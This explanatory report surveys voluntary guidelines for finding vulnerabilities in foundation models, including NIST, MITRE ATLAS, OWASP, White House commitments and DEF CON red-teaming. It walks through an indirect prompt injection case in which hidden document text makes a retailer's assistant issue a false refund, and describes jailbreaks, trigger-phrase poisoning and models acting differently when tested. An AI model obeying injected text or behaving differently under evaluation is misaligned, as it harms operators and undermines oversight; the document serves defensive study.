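# Voluntary guidelines for finding vulnerabilities in foundation models: their content, development and effect on developers

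## What counts as a vulnerability in a model, and what makes guidance voluntary

Governments, standards bodies, universities and industry groups have published voluntary guidelines on how developers should search foundation models (large AI models) for vulnerabilities. Most date from 2023 or later. They cover staged attacks, standard tests, trials of protective measures and the handling of reports from outsiders. Developers are not legally required to follow them.

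*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Its examples include GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. One company trains such a model and many others build products on it, so a weakness in the model can appear in all of those products. US officials use a narrower term, "dual-use foundation model", for one that could also seriously threaten public safety or national security.

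A vulnerability is a weakness in a model, or in the system built around it, that lets someone make it act against the intent of its developer or user. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, a program that turns inputs into outputs, from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as a chat window or a content filter. Customers rarely use a model outside such a system. Terminology is not settled. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, uses "flaw" as the broadest term, covering any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a safety or security policy, with or without malice. It reserves "incident" for an event that has already done harm or broken a policy.

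### Flaws, capabilities and safeguards

Testing can reveal flaws, dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards. A model has a flaw if a tester gets it to repeat private details from its training data. It has a dangerous capability if it could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, whether or not it ever does so for a customer. A safeguard has failed if the developer trained the model to decline such requests but a reworded request, which testers call a jailbreak, still gets an answer. Safeguards also include filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring.

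Guidance often groups these findings together. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guideline, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), has a single glossary entry for "model flaws" covering both security vulnerabilities and weak safeguards. The institute, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), later became CAISI and is now CAISSI. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) recommend that red teams look for both dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities as part of extensive interaction with a model. There is a practical case for this, since the same people may find both.

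Problems arise afterwards because the remedies differ. A developer can address a flaw by retraining the model or redesigning the product, and can strengthen a safeguard that failed. A dangerous capability is not a malfunction, and may be a skill that paying customers want. For example, a model that helps a company find security holes in its own network could also help an attacker find them. For such capabilities, the developer can filter the training data, restrict who gets access, release the model in stages or delay its release.

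Capability and safeguards also need to be tested on different versions of a model. A refusal doesn't show what a model could do, so testers measuring capability need a version with the refusals removed, while those testing safeguards need the released version. Consistent with this, the institute's definition of a dual-use model includes models that ship with safeguards meant to block unsafe uses. Testing safeguards does overlap with finding vulnerabilities, because a failed safeguard defeats the developer's intent and is therefore itself a vulnerability, often caused by a flaw in the model.

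The phrase "vulnerability discovery" can also cause confusion, because it can mean using a model to find flaws in other people's software or testing the model for its own weaknesses. The institute's definition uses the first meaning, counting automated vulnerability discovery among the dangerous tasks a model might perform. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that helps security researchers find unknown software flaws, is an example. Advice from the CVE Program, which assigns identifying numbers to publicly known software flaws, also concerns flaws in software rather than in models. It encourages researchers to use AI to judge whether a software flaw is likely to matter in real installations.

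### Ways of looking

In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a model or system fail. The US military used the name in the 1960s for exercises that imitated the Soviet Union. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six AI exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and found no agreement on purpose, method or what to publish. They judged the US government's 2023 definition, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", too vague to build rules on. They also found that results depended on who was on the team. For example, crowd workers with little time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get and didn't try harder ones. A red team can adapt its attacks to the system it is testing, but Bengio and colleagues warn that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low.

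A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so it can be used to compare a model with other models or with its predecessor. Once most models score near the top, the results no longer distinguish them. Models are also increasingly likely to detect that they are being tested and to behave differently than they would with real users, which is a serious problem because benchmarks are meant to predict behaviour outside the test.

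Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past a model's protections. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote in January 2025 that few techniques existed for judging whether safeguards would hold under real conditions. The institute also wrote that models trained to decline a harmful request often complied when someone reframed it or added text around it.

An uplift study is an experiment with people. One group attempts a task with the model's help, a comparison group attempts it with, say, only an internet search, and the difference between their results is what the model contributed. In a laboratory version, novices use the model to plan and correct a biological procedure, and the experimenters check whether the procedure worked. The method is still unsettled enough that on 24 November 2026 CAISSI asked for public comment on a draft about it, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating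 SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (SI, for "super intelligence", is the term that US federal documents have used for AI since late September 2026.)

Outside researchers and users also find weaknesses that the developer did not think to test for, particularly in uses it did not foresee. Flaw disclosure is the process in which they report a weakness to the developer, and the developer fixes it and makes it public.

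### How far software security practice carries over

Security engineers have spent decades finding, reporting and repairing faults in software. Much of the guidance for AI borrows from their methods, which only partly apply to models.

Conventional software mostly gives the same output for the same input. A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so an attack may work on one run and fail on the next. A tester therefore establishes how often an attack succeeds. If it succeeds in a share *p* of independent attempts, the chance of seeing it succeed at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a success rate of 2 per cent, a tester who tries 20 times has about a 33 per cent chance of seeing the attack succeed, while an attacker who tries 200 times has about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This also means that one failed attempt after a repair is weak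 evidence that the repair worked.

Repairs to models are also less complete than repairs to software, where engineers can often close a hole with a small change to the code. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that researchers have studied images altered to fool image classifiers for more than a decade but have made little progress on a fix. They suggest treating each such weakness as a class, listing individual attacks under it, and allowing more time before publication. They concede that some weaknesses in conventional computing also have no general fix, including Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, and those in the protocol that directs traffic across the internet. In those cases engineers patch the known attacks, make new ones harder and add layers of defence.

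On this basis Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming should become a branch of security red-teaming. Their opponents want separate reporting centres and reward schemes for AI flaws because they think the old structure would hold back a young field. The stronger evidence for merging the two is a comparison of 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on the conventional kind. None of the conventional teams had attacked an AI component, and none of the AI teams had reported attacking the ordinary software around one, although an intruder would use whichever was weaker.

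The fault can lie in the model, in a filter or in the application that uses them. *Building Trust* (2024) places security vulnerabilities in the system, so a model that may produce unsafe images for some prompts does not make the system vulnerable if the application never uses it to make images. NVIDIA, which sells AI hardware and software, likewise holds that the real vulnerabilities are usually in the frameworks and applications, and that giving a model its own CVE number is usually a mistake. CVE rules require a product to break a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which a model that writes something vile on request may not do.

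This view suits model suppliers, and it understates how far one model's weakness can spread. But testing only the model would also miss a lot. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) complain that current practice concentrates on model-level flaws and overlooks failures that arise from interactions between models, users and their surroundings. Companies have not settled what counts as a vulnerability either. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) sorted 140 AI-specific vulnerabilities from vendors' disclosure policies. Vendors accepted reports of attacks on models, such as poisoning training data or copying a model through its answers, in more than 80 per cent of cases. They were much less consistent about faults in AI features, and the travel company Skyscanner described some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models".

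### A hidden instruction, from discovery to fix

A furniture retailer might build a customer-service assistant on a model rented from an AI developer. The assistant reads letters and attachments that people send in, looks up orders and issues refunds. A researcher sends a document containing text that a human reader would not notice. The assistant acts on that text as if the retailer had written it, and refunds an order that nobody has returned.

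Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why it is so persistent by comparing it with SQL injection. In that older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it. Programmers can stop it because a database handles commands and data differently, so they can force it to treat whatever a visitor types as data. A language model receives instructions and documents as one stretch of text, with no such division, and predicts what comes next.

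The researcher repeats the test 20 times, and it works six times. Giving refunds is the assistant's job, so no dangerous capability is involved, and the model's training to refuse forbidden requests does not help. The model's flaw is that it cannot reliably tell the retailer's instructions from a stranger's. The filter lets the document through because it looks for known phrases, and the retailer's design allows an assistant that reads strangers' text to issue refunds.

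So the researcher has to write to at least two parties. According to Longpre and colleagues, a developer needs to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location, yet most reporting forms collect only the model's name. Other developers' models may well have the same weakness, and because recipients do not normally pass reports on, the researcher has to tell each developer.

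The retailer first considers blocking the wording the researcher used. David C advises against relying on lists of blocked phrases, because an attacker can keep rephrasing the instruction. The developer trains the next version to give less weight to commands inside documents, and the retailer marks attachments as outside material. If the attack now works once in 20 tries, the defences have improved but are still no use to a retailer that receives thousands of letters.

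A change in the ordinary software limits the damage. While the assistant is handling a stranger's text, it gets no more permissions than the stranger would have. It can propose a refund, but a separate program with no language model in it checks that the goods came back before any money moves. The retailer also logs the assistant's actions, since a run of failed attempts may show that someone is refining an attack. The researcher then tests again with new wordings and many more runs. The flaw is still in the model, but it no longer leads to refunds for unreturned goods.

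### From advice to law

Whether the developer in this story had to act depends on the kind of document that applied to it. These documents range from advice to statute.

| Step | Who writes it | What follows if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical guidance | Standards bodies, government agencies, academics, industry groups | No legal penalty |
| Public commitment | The companies, often together and at a government's prompting | Criticism and loss of trust, but no penalty under the commitment itself |
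| Testing agreement | A company and a government testing body | Whatever the terms provide; where taking part is voluntary, the testers may simply lose access |
| Code of practice tied to a law | Experts and officials working under that law | A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the law |
| Statute | A legislature | A regulator or court can impose penalties |

The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls its text "voluntary guidelines" and lets each organisation meet the objectives in the way it thinks proportionate. A commitment differs mainly in that developers themselves state what they will do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models, which gave outsiders a text to hold them to. However, Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks, partly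 because companies publish little and no standard audit exists.

Testing agreements are even harder for outsiders to judge when the terms are secret. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*.

Signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is optional, and more than two dozen companies had done so by December 2025, but the duties in the EU AI Act that the code helps them meet are mandatory. California's SB 53, a state law on advanced AI, requires developers to be transparent about their safety frameworks and to report incidents. A duty to disclose how one tests does not specify a testing method, so developers still have to rely largely on the voluntary documents to choose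 attacks and test conditions.

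## Attack lists, company promises and the first mass test, to the end of 2023

Security specialists were compiling catalogues of attacks several years before governments became interested in testing foundation models. These catalogues are the oldest voluntary documents that help a developer choose which attacks to test. The main ones are MITRE ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and the OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications. They overlap, but each sorts the attacks differently.

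### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, started ATLAS in 2020. It modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of how intruders behave inside ordinary computer networks. MITRE (2023) draws ATLAS's entries from real attacks and red-team demonstrations, and suggests that companies use them in their own red-teaming. In one case study, attackers fooled a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system and caused losses of more than $77 million.

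ATLAS sorts attacks by the attacker's aim at each point in an intrusion. MITRE calls these aims tactics, and the methods for achieving them techniques. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), in its July release, has 16 tactics. Fourteen, such as gathering information about a target or stealing passwords, have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack tailored to it. This overlap suggests that an attack on an AI system mostly follows the course of an ordinary intrusion, which gives some support to Sinha and colleagues' view that AI red teams need conventional security skills.

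An attacker might first read papers and blog posts by a company's researchers to learn what kind of model it uses. She could then download a similar public model, train it to stand in for the company's, and look for inputs that fool it before sending any to the company's model. MITRE notes that preparation done offline is difficult to counter. A company that watched only its own logs would see no sign of the attack until those inputs arrived.

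MITRE also grades each technique as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized". For example, it grades learning about a company from its technical blog as only "feasible", but collecting public models and datasets for use in an attack as "realized". A red team with little time can start with the "realized" techniques.

The catalogue has grown as AI systems have developed. MITRE added a tactic for remotely controlling compromised AI systems in April 2024, and one for moving between parts of a company's AI environment in October 2025. It pointed out that agents, AI systems that take actions with little supervision, commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, reported more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 new case studies and a move to monthly releases. The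 16 contributing organisations include banks, security firms and a hospital group. Few are known for developing foundation models, so the additions probably reflect the concerns of companies that use and defend AI systems more than those of developers.

### NIST's taxonomy

NIST's catalogue is closer to a textbook. It began as a draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, which one NIST author wrote with four from MITRE. A new draft, AI 100-2, replaced it in March 2023, and NIST published the first full edition as voluntary guidelines in January 2024. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) revised and restructured that edition in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which they state has no legal force and gives nobody a legal defence.

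They classify each attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The system is either predictive (it classifies or forecasts) or generative (it produces text, images or other content), and the stage is either training or deployment.

Three of the goals come from conventional security. An attack on availability stops other users from getting timely service, an attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants, and an attack on privacy extracts restricted information such as training data. For generative systems, the taxonomy has a fourth goal, misuse, which includes jailbreaks and other ways of getting around the owner's restrictions on the system.

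An attacker's access largely determines which of the main classes of attack are possible.

| Class of attack | What the attacker does | Access needed | Stage | Usual goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Adds or changes training examples | Some of the training data | Training | Integrity, availability |
| Model poisoning | Supplies or alters a model so that it has hidden behaviour | The model's parameters | Training | Integrity, availability |
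| Evasion | Changes an input slightly so that a predictive system gets it wrong | Inputs to the system | Deployment | Integrity |
| Direct prompting, including jailbreaks | Sends the model requests worded to defeat its restrictions | Ordinary use of the model | Deployment | Misuse, privacy, integrity |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read | The document or web page | Deployment | Integrity, privacy, availability |
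| Data extraction and membership inference | Questions the model to recover training data, or to learn whether a record was in it | Ordinary use of the model | Deployment | Privacy |
| Fine-tuning circumvention | Trains the model further to remove its refusals | The model's parameters, or a service for customising it | After release | Misuse |

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and works through the normal interface. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, but recommend white-box attacks for testing a system against the worst possible attacker. If a model's parameters are secret, usually only the developer and people it trusts can run that test.

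Poisoning is a particular worry for foundation models because developers gather training data from so much of the web. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a domain on the list and replace its pages. The attacker may need to change only a small part of the dataset. The new text might train the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, and researchers have found that such hidden behaviour can survive later safety training. As a basic defence, the dataset's publisher can issue a cryptographic hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) for each page, and the developer can reject pages that no longer match. This does not help if the page was already malicious when the publisher made the hash.

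Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that most defences are weak. Engineers can prove that some cryptographic methods are secure under stated conditions, but nobody has such proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Some theoretical results also show limits on what common defences can achieve. Developers use many defences only because they seem to work. The taxonomy also doesn't define an acceptable level of risk. A developer can learn from it which attacks to try, but would have to decide how many attempts to make and what success rate should delay a release.

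The taxonomy covers only part of vulnerability discovery. It leaves out faults that appear without an attacker, such as inaccuracy, and does not distinguish between kinds of misuse. A tester could use it to plan ways to get past a model's refusal to help with a weapon, but would need other guidance to judge whether the help was useful.

NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026. The draft focuses on agents, has a separate index of attacks on them, and is open for comment until 18 December.

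### The OWASP Top 10

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of common security problems for software developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* reports that Steve Wilson, chief product officer at Contrast Security, wrote the first version of OWASP's list for large language models (LLMs) alone over a weekend in spring 2023, because there was no comprehensive guide to the subject. The companies that supply generative models did not lead the work. By version 0.9, OWASP (2023) counted more than 440 members and more than 125 active contributors. Paganini (2023) reported the release of version 1.0 on 3 August.

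OWASP ranks weaknesses by how much they matter to someone building a product, rather than grouping them by the attacker's goal, access or stage. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 order. Prompt injection comes first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency (giving a system more power to act than its task requires). Next are supply chain weaknesses, data and model poisoning, and unbounded consumption (heavy use that runs up costs or slows the service). The last four are misinformation, exposure of hidden context such as the developer's instructions, weaknesses in how a system stores and searches text for the model, and improper output handling (other software acting on a model's output without checking it).

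The order of OWASP's *LLM Top 10* has changed as the products have changed. Excessive agency has risen from sixth in the 2025 edition to third now, and improper output handling has fallen from fifth to tenth.

The 2026 ranking is the first to use incident data. The project team started with 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to Cyber Security News. It weighted practitioners' votes at about 75 per cent and the incidents at about 25 per cent. The weights matter because Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners put prompt injection first, although relatively few recorded incidents involve it. They may still be right, since a company that discovers a data leak may never learn that an injected instruction caused it. But voters may also be repeating the previous lists. In OWASP's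 announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the project, says that votes and incidents agree best on excessive agency.

All three catalogues would cover the case of the furniture retailer's assistant, which issued a refund because of hidden text in a document. An analyst using ATLAS would trace the attack from the preparation of the document, through its entry into the retailer's system, to the loss of money. NIST would classify it as an indirect prompt injection during deployment, by someone who controls a document and wants to violate integrity. In OWASP's list, the retailer would find it under prompt injection and excessive agency. The excessive agency entry leads most directly to the repair that worked, which was to limit what the assistant could do. Companies can also combine the catalogues, because OWASP (2026) maps its entries to NIST's work and to ATLAS.

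### The AI Risk Management Framework

In January 2023, NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* at the request of Congress. It covers who in a company should test a system and what should happen when they find a problem, which a list of attacks does not. The voluntary framework applies to all kinds of AI and to organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it, so it contains little that is specific to foundation models.

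It divides the work into four functions. Govern covers the organisation itself, including its policies, its training and who is responsible for which risks, and it underlies the other three. Under Map, the organisation establishes what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests the system and tracks identified risks, including security risks. Under Manage, it decides which risks to deal with first, whether to go ahead with the system, and how to respond to incidents.

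The retailer would use Map to record that its assistant reads documents from strangers and can issue refunds. Under Measure it would find out how often a hidden instruction works, and under Manage it would decide whether to restrict refunds before launch. Under Govern it would decide in advance who has the authority to delay the launch. Security testing falls mainly under Measure, but its results only affect the product if someone has done the work under the other functions.

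NIST did not prescribe particular tests or an acceptable level of risk, so one developer can follow the framework faithfully with a few days of testing by its staff, while another has outside specialists test its models for months.

NIST (2026) announced a draft successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, on 9 December 2026 and asked for public comment. The illustration published with the announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so companies that have organised their work around these four functions can probably keep that structure. Version 1.0 remains the finished text while NIST collects comments.

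### What companies promised the White House

Six months after NIST published the framework, the Biden administration obtained promises directly from developers. On 21 July 2023 it announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024, which made 16 companies in all. They made eight promises:

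1. to test their models through internal and external red-teaming;
2. to share information with governments and each other about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
3. to protect unreleased model parameters against theft, including theft by insiders;
4. to give outsiders incentives to find and report weaknesses;
5. to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
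6. to report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses are suitable;
7. to give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. to develop advanced AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

In the first promise, the companies committed to developing a specialised red-teaming regime, drawing on independent experts, for all major public releases of new models within scope. They would pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, bias and discrimination, a model's ability to copy itself, and what it can do when connected to tools or physical systems. The companies also promised to disclose their red-teaming procedures publicly.

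But in the July text, promises about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. The red-teaming promise therefore did not cover models already in use or new but less powerful ones. Because it concerned public releases, it also did not cover powerful models that a company kept for its own staff. The companies did not specify how long the tests should last, how much access outside experts should get or what result should stop a release.

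In the fourth promise, the companies acknowledged that weaknesses may remain even after thorough red-teaming. They agreed to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report them responsibly, or to add their AI systems to existing bounty programmes. The promise covered unsafe behaviour as well as conventional security holes, which went beyond what software companies normally paid for. Each company could decide which reports would qualify, how much to pay and how fast to respond.

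The White House gave no agency the job of checking whether companies kept their promises, and there was no common form for reporting progress. Anyone who wanted to check had to rely mainly on what each company chose to publish. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

### The test at DEF CON

Three weeks after the July announcement, several of these companies let members of the public attack their models at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. The AI Village, a volunteer group that holds events at the conference, organised the test with two non-profits, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI. The White House had announced its support in May. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied models, and Scale AI provided the software people used to access them.

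Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and could choose among 21 tasks. These included getting a model to reveal a credit card number hidden in its instructions, do arithmetic incorrectly and make up damaging claims about a real person. The screen did not show which company had made the model. Participants submitted the conversations they thought had succeeded, and judges awarded points.

In their 2024 report, the organisers counted 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations. Participants succeeded in about 15 per cent of the conversations. Some of the best methods, such as asking the model to write a story or play a role, are hard for a filter to catch because they look much like ordinary use.

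The 15 per cent is an average over easy and hard tasks and over experienced hackers and beginners, and it includes conversations abandoned after two messages as failures, so it is not an estimate of how often an attack on a language model works. A determined attacker with a month to work would do better. The organisers did not rank the companies' models, so a customer could not use the results to choose the safest one.

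The visitors were as short of time as the crowd workers whom Feffer and colleagues describe, so they may not have tested harder areas at all. The event also had only one round. Companies could use the conversations to improve their models, but the participants did not return to check whether the repairs worked.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its definition of AI red-teaming, which Feffer and colleagues judged too vague, described testing for flaws, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". These flaws could include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and risks from misuse. The definition covers both checking whether a model writes biased job advertisements and checking whether it can help to make a nerve agent, although these tests need different experts and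 different versions of the model.

Biden gave NIST, part of the Commerce Department, 270 days to write guidelines that would enable developers to carry out such tests, especially on dual-use foundation models. Following the guidelines would be voluntary. NIST's guideline on managing misuse came out of this instruction.

Reporting, however, was mandatory for the largest models. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Their developers had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning, who held the models' parameters, how they protected those parameters, and how the models had performed in red-team tests based on NIST's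 guidance.

Until NIST wrote that guidance, developers had to report the results of any tests they had already done on certain dangers, including whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or replicate itself. A company that had run few tests therefore had little to report.

The reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports but did not finalise it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. NIST's voluntary work depended less on the order. Two months after the revocation, Vassilev and colleagues published a new edition of the attack taxonomy, with contributors from the US and UK government institutes for testing AI.

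### One name for different activities

Feffer and colleagues published their comparison of six red-teaming exercises in January 2024, while NIST was starting on its guidelines. The exercises were Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's of GPT-4, DeepMind's of Gopher, Anthropic's of two versions of Claude, and the event at DEF CON.

The exercises had little in common beyond the name. Some teams were made up of experts in subjects such as law, medicine or national security, others were crowd workers or conference visitors, and in one case language models generated the attacks. Experts usually had more time and sometimes received versions of the model without its safeguards, whereas crowds had limited time and could query only what the developer allowed. Microsoft and OpenAI used early results to decide what to examine next, while the other exercises had one round. Broad aims, such as finding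 "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones, such as Anthropic's search for national security risks in Claude 2.

A company's statement that it has red-teamed its model is therefore almost uninformative without further detail, because it could refer to a weekend of attempts by strangers or to months of work by specialists. Nonetheless, in a survey of staff at leading AI laboratories that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98 per cent of respondents agreed that laboratories should commission external red teams before they deploy powerful models.

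Feffer and colleagues warned that red-teaming came close to "security theater" when people offered it as the answer to every risk. They proposed a list of questions for organisers to answer about each exercise. Before the test, organisers would state the model version, the active safeguards, what they were looking for and what would count as success. During the test, they would record who was on the team, what access and resources the members had, and whether those resources were realistic for an attacker. Afterwards, they would report the findings, the cost, the planned fixes and who was responsible for making them.

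Few of the published accounts came close to this. Examples of harmful behaviour were public for only three of the six exercises. Anthropic released the full set of 38,961 attacks from one of its tests, which other developers could try on their own models. The organisers of the other three exercises withheld the details, sometimes because they judged them too sensitive. Withholding working instructions for a weapon is reasonable, but without the details outsiders could not tell how thoroughly the red team had searched.

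## NIST's draft guideline on misuse, 2024 to 2026

Executive Order 14110 gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for testing dual-use foundation models. On the last day, 26 July 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The second draft, published on 15 January 2025, is about three times as long, mostly because of new appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse.

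The first draft of AI 800-1 was one of five products that the Commerce Department announced that day, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), a law firm's summary, covers two others that developers can use alongside it. One is the final version of the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework that covers some of the risks AI 800-1 leaves out, such as bias. The other is Dioptra, a free, open-source package for testing AI software against adversarial attacks. AI 800-1 complements Dioptra with advice on which kinds of misuse to look for, how to measure them and what to do about the results.

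### What the guideline covers

Both drafts concern deliberate misuse that could seriously harm public safety. The institute's examples are help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and sexual images of children or of real people who have not consented. The guideline does not cover accidents. The first draft also explicitly excludes bias, discrimination and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). Smaller, specialised models are also outside its scope, although people can misuse some of them, such as certain image generators.

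It is harder to tell which large models the guideline covers. The definition requires at least tens of billions of parameters, and either high performance on dangerous tasks or the potential to reach it through easy modification. In their comments on the first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, estimated that developers had released at least 180 models large enough and trained in the relevant way. They thought few, if any, posed serious risks, but warned that companies might read the definition differently.

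The institute wrote the guideline mainly for the company that first develops a model. It set seven objectives, and under each one it listed practices, detailed recommendations and documents that would show what the company had done. A company can keep these documents private, publish them or show them only to selected parties. It can also meet an objective in another way, preferably explaining why its method works at least as well.

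In the second draft, the institute limited the guideline to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. For example, a model that repeats the contents of a common chemistry textbook adds little marginal risk, even if its answers look alarming. The first draft also recommended comparing a model with other available tools, but only as one recommendation among many.

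### Forecasting misuse and guarding the model

A hypothetical company of 200 people is planning a model for professional programmers. The company expects the model to be good at finding mistakes in code, including ones an intruder could exploit. It intends to sell access online and keep the model's parameters secret.

The first objective is to identify potential misuse before training begins. The company starts with "proxy models", models already in use with similar capabilities, and looks at how people have misused them and how well their safeguards have worked. It then writes threat profiles, each of which names an attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the tasks the model would make easier, and the harm itself. A criminal gang that wants a ransom and a foreign government that wants secrets would use the same capability differently, so they need separate profiles. For each profile,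 the company estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The suggested records are the proxy models, the list of profiles, the reasons for thinking the list is adequate, and the risk assessments.

The cyber appendix has a simple calculation the company could use. If the model takes over a task that fills 20 per cent of the gang's working time, the gang can do in 80 hours what used to take 100, so it can attempt 25 per cent more attacks (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). If such attacks cost their victims $200 million a year, the model adds $50 million to those losses. The institute warns that the true figure could be lower, because the extra targets may be harder to break into, or higher, because cheaper attacks may attract more criminals.

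The result also depends on the baseline. If models that are already public save the gang 10 per cent of its original working time, the new model raises the number of attacks by only 12.5 per cent, and the added cost falls to $25 million. Comparing a new model with those already public is a fair way to judge one release, but it can hide a trend. If five developers, one after another, release models that each add 10 per cent to the number of attacks, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, although attacks have risen by a total of 61 per cent. The guideline also contains no figure for how much added harm is too much.

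The second objective is to plan. In the first draft, the institute recommended that a company set a risk threshold, the level of misuse risk it considers unacceptable, for each threat profile. Schuett and colleagues objected that estimates of risk were still too unreliable to decide whether to release a model. They preferred thresholds for capabilities, which are easier to measure. Under their approach, a company would proceed only if the model lacked a given capability or adequate safeguards were in place.

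The second draft omits the earlier recommendation to set risk thresholds. Instead, it recommends that a company decide which safeguards each expected capability would require, given the company's own tolerance for risk. For example, a company might decide to give only vetted security firms access to a model that can break into a well-defended operating system without help. The institute also recommends writing down what the company will do if tests show that its planned safeguards are inadequate, but it leaves the company to define "adequate".

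The third objective is to protect the model from theft. In the second draft the institute added "if necessary" to the objective's title, which makes sense for developers who publish their parameters anyway. The invented company relies on secrecy, so the objective applies to it in full. It would consider dishonest employees as well as outside intruders, hire specialists to try to break in, and limit who can access the parameters, perhaps by requiring two people to act together. It would then keep a summary of the evidence and of its security measures.

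The draft states in unusually firm wording that a company relying on secrecy should develop the model only once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and should adjust or halt development if it learns that the risk has grown. However, the cyber appendix lists foreign governments as possible thieves, and a company of 200 people may be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service. The company would have to judge whether such a service is likely to want its model.

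### Measuring what the model can do

Under the fourth objective, the company measures the model's capabilities and then tests its safeguards. It measures capabilities during training, after training and when the model is part of a product. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends starting with cheap, automated tests, because a model that fails easy tasks probably cannot do harder ones. If the results are unclear or worrying, the company moves on to slower and more precise tests.

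Testers also need to get the best performance they can out of the model, which evaluators call elicitation. They can improve the prompts, give the model tools or train it further. A gang may have more time and money for this than the testers had, so the company has to allow for that when it interprets a low score. The company should also keep test questions out of the training data and measure any overlap.

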